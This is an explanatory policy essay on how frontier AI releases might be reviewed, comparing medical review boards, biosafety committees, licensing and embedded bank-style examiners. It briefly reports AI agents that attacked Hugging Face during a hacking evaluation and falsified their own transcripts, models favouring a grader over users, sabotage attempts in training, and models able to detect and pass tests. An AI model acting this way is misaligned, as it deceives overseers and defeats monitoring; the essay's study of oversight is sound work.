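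Payment is easier to take out of the developer's control. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law. Legislators could extend that charge to cover audits and have the state pay the auditors from the money collected. The auditors' income would still come from the industry, but no single company could threaten to take it away.

That would copy two of the four changes in Gujarat, the assigned auditor and the common fund. Someone would still have to check the auditors' work, since an auditor who is sure of the next assignment has little reason to work hard. A competent body would also have to make the assignments. Illinois has put its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge of administering its law, and that office would have to learn to tell good AI auditors from bad ones.

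## Arguments for and against a medical-style board for AI

People who ask for an "IRB for AI" may want a medical board's independence, its power to forbid things, or both. The table compares the bodies described so far on the six questions.

| Body | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | What can it see? | Can it stop anything? | What can it publish? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, judging itself | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything | Yes, if it chooses | What it chooses | METR, by agreement |
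| OpenAI's safety committees | OpenAI | OpenAI | What staff bring them | Board committee can halt a release | What OpenAI chooses | No routine outside check |
| Hospital or university IRB | The institution | The institution | What researchers submit | Yes | Usually nothing | FDA and OHRP, rarely |
| Commercial IRB | Sponsor picks the board | Sponsor | What the sponsor submits | Yes | Usually nothing | FDA and OHRP, rarely |
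| Data monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | Sponsor | Results for each treatment | No, it recommends | Little during the trial | FDA can ask for its records |
| Boards at Stanford, DeepMind, Axon and Meta | Mostly the organisation under review | Mostly the same organisation | Varies | Stanford's can hold up grants; Meta's rules on posts | Varies; DeepMind's panel was free to publish | Mainly the press |
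| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Donors or the developer | Much of what staff see, or an agreed part | No | Findings, subject to redaction or approval | No routine outside check |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | What they reasonably need | No | Company publishes a redacted copy | No designated inspector |

In almost every row, the organisation under review, or one that wants the work to go ahead, appoints the reviewers. This is equally true of American medical boards, which stand out because they can forbid a study and nobody at the institution can overrule them. Among the AI bodies, only a committee of OpenAI's own board has similar power over a release. The embedded evaluators know far more about the models than most outsiders but have no power to stop a release.

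The medical board's power is therefore a better reason to copy it than its independence is. But a board also needs a standard for using that power, and the Common Rule's standard was written for a different problem.

### A model release before a medical board

The imagined model solved 66 of 100 hacking tasks and so crossed its developer's threshold. The developer has added safeguards and wants to offer the model to 100 million customers. An ordinary medical board would have nothing to review, because a product launch is not research, and a patient in a hospital that hackers attack is not a research subject. Suppose Congress tells the board to apply the Common Rule's approval criteria anyway, with the customers as the subjects.

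The developer must first minimise the risks, and the board could judge this much as a medical board would for a drug trial. It could make the developer give the model to people who defend hospitals and power grids a month before anyone else, so they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. It could also require the developer to keep the model on its own servers, since nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copies. Engineers can check whether the developer has done these things.

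The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits, and the board would need a new standard for judging this. In the arthritis trial only 18 people take the drug, so the board knows how many people it could directly harm, but an AI model has no such limit. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the imagined release might cause $300 billion of damage and is worth $1 billion to its customers, whether it is worthwhile depends on the probability of that damage. At 1 in 10,000 the expected damage is $30 million and the release looks worthwhile, but at 1 in 100 the expected damage is $3 billion and it does not. The board cannot tell from a score of 66 on a hacking test which probability is closer. Even members who agreed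 on the probability might disagree about whether to treat an irreversible disaster as just a very large loss.

The choice of subjects must be fair. The board cannot apply this criterion as written, because nobody chooses the victims of a cyberattack, but the reason behind it still matters. The developer's customers would receive most of the benefits, while a small hospital with old software and no security staff might face more danger than a large bank. The board could make the developer offer such hospitals free help, but it would need a new rule to decide how much help is enough.

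The developer cannot meet the requirement for informed consent. It can show 100 million customers a form, but it cannot ask the other eight billion people an attack might affect, and if each of them could refuse, nobody could release anything. Under the Common Rule, a board can ordinarily waive consent only when the risk is minimal, and this model is before the board because it has crossed a danger threshold. For the same reason, the developer cannot meet the separate requirement to document consent.

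The board could handle the remaining criteria reasonably well. It can ask who reads reports of misuse, which findings would make the developer withdraw the model, and who confirms that the filters are running. It can also ask how long the developer keeps customers' conversations and what extra protection it gives to children. Catching misuse can conflict with protecting privacy, because staff will catch more attackers if they read more of customers' conversations.

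A medical-style board could protect customers fairly well, but it would have no method for judging the danger to everyone else, and that danger is the main reason to want a board for AI.

### Arguments for a board

The oldest argument for a board is that nobody should judge their own case. It assumes that developers have a strong interest in a particular answer and that someone else could judge with less bias. Evidence for the first assumption has grown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed limits on the AI race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. If so, it owes about $414 billion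 whether or not it releases its next model, which gives it a strong reason to find that the model is safe.

The second assumption is less certain, because a government may want its own companies to win the AI race. The argument supports outside judgement only if the outsiders have less at stake than the developers.

Another argument is that most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have not agreed to the risk, unlike volunteers in a drug trial. Companies that run chemical plants also impose risks on their neighbours, but the law can make them insure against accidents or compensate the victims. The Common Dreams article argues that these remedies cannot work for a catastrophic or existential harm, because nobody can pay for it afterwards, so a public authority must be able to stop the activity beforehand.

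This argument is strong if such harms are a real possibility, as developers themselves say they are. But it does not show that the authority should be a board of experts. Elected governments usually decide whether to accept risks, such as those from cars and power stations, on behalf of people who never consented to them. Experts can estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special right to decide how much danger the public should accept. A board would need either a risk limit set by somebody with that right or members who represent the public better than the single outsider on an American medical board does.

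*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the communities that surveillance or automated weapons would harm most should share the power to veto military uses of AI. This proposal is easier to apply to a surveillance system aimed at a known minority than to a general-purpose model, which could harm almost anyone.

Sahoo and colleagues also argue that review without a veto can be worse than no review, because an organisation that has documented its ethical concerns may feel that it has dealt with them, even if it changes nothing. They illustrate another weakness, the spreading of responsibility, with a simple model. Responsibility is divided equally among *n* people in a chain of decisions, and each additional person coordinates with the rest with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six people and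 α = 0.95, this is 0.95⁵/6, or about 13%, and a veto raises it to 100%.

Sahoo and colleagues, however, assumed the 100% by setting enforceability to its maximum once someone has a veto. This leaves out the possibility that the person uses the veto badly. Coast IRB had a veto and approved a fictitious device that two other boards had rejected.

Still, requiring approval before release can prevent harm, while disclosure, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic, would only record it. But the best evidence may come only from use, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. In that case, a board could allow a small release first and require the developer to seek approval again before expanding it.

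Finally, a standing board could learn from its own decisions. If it lets one model go ahead with certain safeguards, the next developer knows roughly what to provide, and the board has to explain itself if it asks for more. This works only if the board publishes its reasons. Medical boards have made decisions for half a century without producing much shared precedent, partly because they rarely publish, so 43 clinics could get very different answers about the same study. An AI board would also have few cases, about 20 a year if five developers each brought it four models, though it could examine each one closely.

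### What would the board judge, and by what measure?

A critic can object that a medical board is the wrong model because, under the Common Rule, it should not consider the long-range effects of research, which are the main worry about AI. Congress could leave this restriction out of an AI law, and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has shown that a panel can consider effects on society without rejecting every proposal. But a board free to consider every social effect of a model could reject the model because of the opinions it expresses or the jobs it might replace.

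Limiting a board to a narrower list of dangers would make it much harder to misuse. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the US government block models because of only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants protections against political favouritism. A board with this mandate would have to ignore many harms that people care about, including unemployment.

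Even for these four risks, nobody has agreed how much is acceptable. Aviation has a mature standard: under US guidance for large airliners, engineers should expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They can work towards this figure because they know how often many individual parts fail. AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophes, and experts can be wrong about much simpler quantities. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while METR's central estimate of the overall acceleration at Anthropic was about two times.

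The best reply is that developers already make this decision without an agreed measure. A developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk for everyone else, whether or not it can state that level. A board would face the same uncertainty but would have less to gain from deciding in favour of a launch. This is a convincing reason to let a board decide, but it doesn't give the board a standard to apply, and boards without a clear standard tend to be inconsistent.

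The speed of AI development creates a different problem. A medical board approves a fixed plan, and researchers need its approval again before they change it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every 40 days. A board that took 44 days over a full review, the average at American university boards in the RAND study, would still be reviewing one model when the next was ready. Developers also change safeguards, tools and instructions between models, which can matter as much as the model itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports that Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that a serious danger may appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never try.

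A board could approve a range of changes instead of a single version. The FDA already lets makers of AI-based medical devices seek advance approval for a described set of later modifications. An AI board might allow any update that keeps the same safeguards and does not raise the hacking score by more than five points, and require a new review for anything else. The developer would know which updates needed a new review, but the board would have to check the scores, because the developer would have a reason to understate any increase above the limit.

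### Who would serve, and what could they see?

Few people both understand frontier models well enough to judge them and have no ties to a developer. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article carried by Formosa Deportiva, describes an industry worth trillions of dollars turning to a handful of small outside groups, most of them nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main problem was money, because nobody had settled who would pay evaluators.

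The shortage of experts is real but may be manageable, because there are so few frontier developers. A board with 50 full-time experts, each costing $1 million a year, would need $50 million a year, an eighth of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest annually in evaluation. Experts with past ties to a company could stay out of decisions about it, and a waiting period could keep members from joining a developer as soon as they leave the board. Pay is a larger difficulty, because the people best qualified for the board could often earn far more at the companies they would review.

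Secrecy is harder to deal with. The information a company most wants to protect is often what a reviewer most needs, as a person familiar with past disputes told Reuters in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For instance, a developer's training method may be both its most valuable secret and the best clue to whether its model has learned to deceive.

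But a need for secrecy doesn't justify letting the developer judge the evidence, only restricting who reads it. Board members could read it on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) suggests a public register of AI projects like the registers of clinical trials, where drug companies enter their trials without giving up their trade secrets. A register of releases could show the public how the board voted and what conditions it set, though readers would have to trust its account of the evidence.

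### Delay, false reassurance and lack of power

A board's delays could help less careful rivals, which is also Anthropic's argument against pausing development unilaterally. Drug regulation suggests the delays could be long. According to Amodei, a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, which is longer than commercial chatbots have existed.

A law that covered every frontier developer in the country would remove most of this disadvantage at home, because the careful company's rivals would have to wait too. It would not bind developers abroad, so the argument still applies wherever a foreign rival is close behind. The argument also leaves out the benefits of delay. Amodei himself now thinks that one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety research.

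Review could also protect the largest companies from competition. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that continuous supervision is expensive, which can strengthen firms able to afford it and make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. Some critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation partly for this reason. Congress could exempt models trained with computing power below a set limit, as Amodei proposes, but a start-up whose models passed the limit would still face costs that established rivals could absorb more easily.

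A weak board could be worse than none if people trusted it. Hill thinks that evaluators whom a company chooses, restricts and can ignore would look much like an internal compliance department, which the company could set up on its own. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, makes a similar point about social media in *Slippery slop*. She writes that Meta's experiments in self-governance seemed designed to keep the government away, and that later trials revealed the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to young people.

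This objection has the most support from medicine. If the imaginary trial that Coast approved had been real, its volunteers could not have known how little work the board had done before approving it. A regulator could reduce the danger by testing an AI board with mock cases, as GAO suggested for medical boards, and publishing the results. Also, the alternative to a weak board is often the developer's own assurance, which is no more reliable. But a board that cannot refuse, or never does, should not call its decisions approvals.

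Medical boards can enforce their decisions because researchers need federal money or the FDA's acceptance of their data. Most frontier developers need neither, so a board without legal authority could only advise them. That advice could still be useful. Ziegler said that evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision by recording a danger before release. The company could not then claim ignorance in court if the danger turned out to be real. Axon, however, ignored the clear advice its board gave before the company announced its drones.

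The US government has shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Nobody outside those talks could know what evidence had justified the restrictions or what had changed, and a company with better political connections might have negotiated better terms. This is a good argument for giving the power to stop releases to a body with published criteria.

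Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on testing and transparency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead suggested an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire quickly and might understand the technology better than a new government office. But developers would be judging one another. Although each has a reason to be strict with its rivals, all would benefit from lenient rules.

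### Biosafety committees

Jordan argues that institutional biosafety committees are a better model for AI than medicine's review boards, which are the best-known model. These committees review experiments with altered genetic material at American universities and laboratories. They ask whether something dangerous could escape and harm people outside the experiment, which is close to the question the Common Rule leaves out.

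The system began in the mid-1970s, when researchers called for a voluntary halt to some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they understood the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, then issued guidelines that require more review for more dangerous work. Laboratories can buy genetically altered mice without review. To create some altered rodents, they only have to notify their institution's biosafety committee when the work begins. Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat it requires approval from the committee and the director of the NIH. The committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution.

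Jordan proposes a similar system of four risk groups for AI, in which local committees would send the most dangerous projects to a national committee. The lowest group would contain programs such as games that adjust to a player's ability. Fixed categories should make decisions more consistent, since each local committee would not have to define risk for itself.

A committee like this might have helped at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike a board that reviews only launches, it would have reviewed the hacking evaluation, because the test deliberately combined a dangerous ability with weakened safeguards. It would have asked whether the agents could reach the internet and who was watching them. OpenAI would also have needed the committee's permission to restart after the outage, though the committee could still have made a mistake if nobody told it about the message board that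 staff had found in May.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but it did not adopt the committee with outside members. The levels also work less well for AI, because a biologist usually knows which microbe is in the flask before an experiment begins, while a developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. Biosafety committees also have the familiar weakness that institutions appoint their own. The guidelines bind mainly institutions that receive NIH money for such research, so it would take a law to bind a private AI developer in the same way.

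### A monitoring committee for a training run

A biosafety committee approves research at the start, but some dangers develop later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for. A data monitoring committee for AI could watch for this during training.

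Such a committee could agree on a stopping rule with the developer before training begins. Suppose an early version of a model tries to sabotage two of every 10,000 tasks, or an average of 10 in a batch of 50,000. If the true rate stays the same and the attempts are independent, only about one batch in 20,000 would have 25 or more attempts by chance. The committee could have training pause when a batch reaches 25. The early version would serve as the comparison group, much as the placebo group did in the trial of heart drugs.

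The comparison with medicine is weaker in one important respect, because AI agents can falsify evidence of their own behavior, while patients in a trial cannot fake survival. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own transcripts. If the number of detected sabotage attempts fell from 10 to two, the model might have become safer or better at hiding them. The committee would have to test the monitor as well, for example by planting known cases of sabotage and counting how many it detects.

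The committee would also need the backing of a regulator, as medical committees have. Otherwise a developer could ignore its recommendation and continue training.

### Licensing models like drugs or aircraft

In June, Amodei compared frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed. He favours a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can use them. Under his proposal, a government agency or authorised private organisations would test every model above a certain level of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release. Khan also cites the regulation of drugs, banks and nuclear materials as precedents for compulsory testing and independent supervision, and the Common Dreams article calls for licences.

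Amodei runs a company that such a system would regulate, which can count for or against his proposal. The power he is asking for could cost Anthropic a lot of money, but Anthropic might also cope with it better than smaller competitors. He opposed detailed rules two years earlier because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and regulators might have imposed useless requirements while missing the real risks. That was a reasonable argument for waiting, but he believes the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

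A licensing requirement would give the board the power to block a model, because selling one without a licence would be illegal. It would also put the burden of proof on the company. A drug company must show that its product works and is acceptably safe, while in most of the United States a regulator who wanted to stop an AI model would have to find an existing law that the company had broken.

Safety is much harder to prove for AI, however. If testers run *n* independent tests and see no serious harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model causes serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, they would need about 30,000 tests with no such harm. That is feasible, but a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean about 100,000 serious incidents if customers used the model a billion times. To show that a billion uses would cause fewer than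 one incident on average, testers would need about three billion harm-free tests, all resembling real use, and a model that can detect tests could pass every one. A regulator would therefore have to rely partly on other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model and whether its safeguards would limit the damage.

To catch dangers that arise before release, the law would also have to require a licence for training and internal use. Amodei's June proposal concerned deployment. Three months later he asked for outside evaluators who would also examine training, but he did not promise them any power to stop training.

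### Examiners inside the bank

Amodei cited bank supervision as the precedent for those evaluators. Hill told CNBC that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and that in extreme cases the authorities can close it. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the examiners' access but none of these powers.

In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposes a new federal office that would place technically skilled supervisors in every frontier laboratory from the earliest stages of a model's design. The supervisors could make a company correct its failures. They would also run stress tests like those for banks, in which a developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had taken control of a power grid or a payment network. The developer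 would not see the scenarios beforehand, so it could not rehearse for them.

This design would cover internal models, and examiners who stay all year can follow changes that a board that meets once a month would miss. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do. Hughes would move senior examiners to a different developer after three years, while one of the main bank regulators sets the limit at five. Even in banking, rotation is not always required. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the GAO repeated its concern that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. An AI examiner would also soon run out of new developers to move to, because there are only a handful at the frontier.

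Hill and Hughes both acknowledge that bank examiners missed or tolerated serious problems before several major failures. Examiners can also lose powers while keeping the same access. FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* describes an October 2026 complaint by Senator Elizabeth Warren about new rules for examiners. She says two of the agencies now let examiners act on a weakness in a bank's cybersecurity only if serious financial harm is "likely", and no longer if it is possible or plausible.

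A rule that allowed intervention only when harm was likely would make an AI supervisor almost useless against catastrophes. An examiner who believed that a training run had a 5% chance of causing one would have to let the run continue. A workable rule would have to set a lower probability threshold for greater harms.
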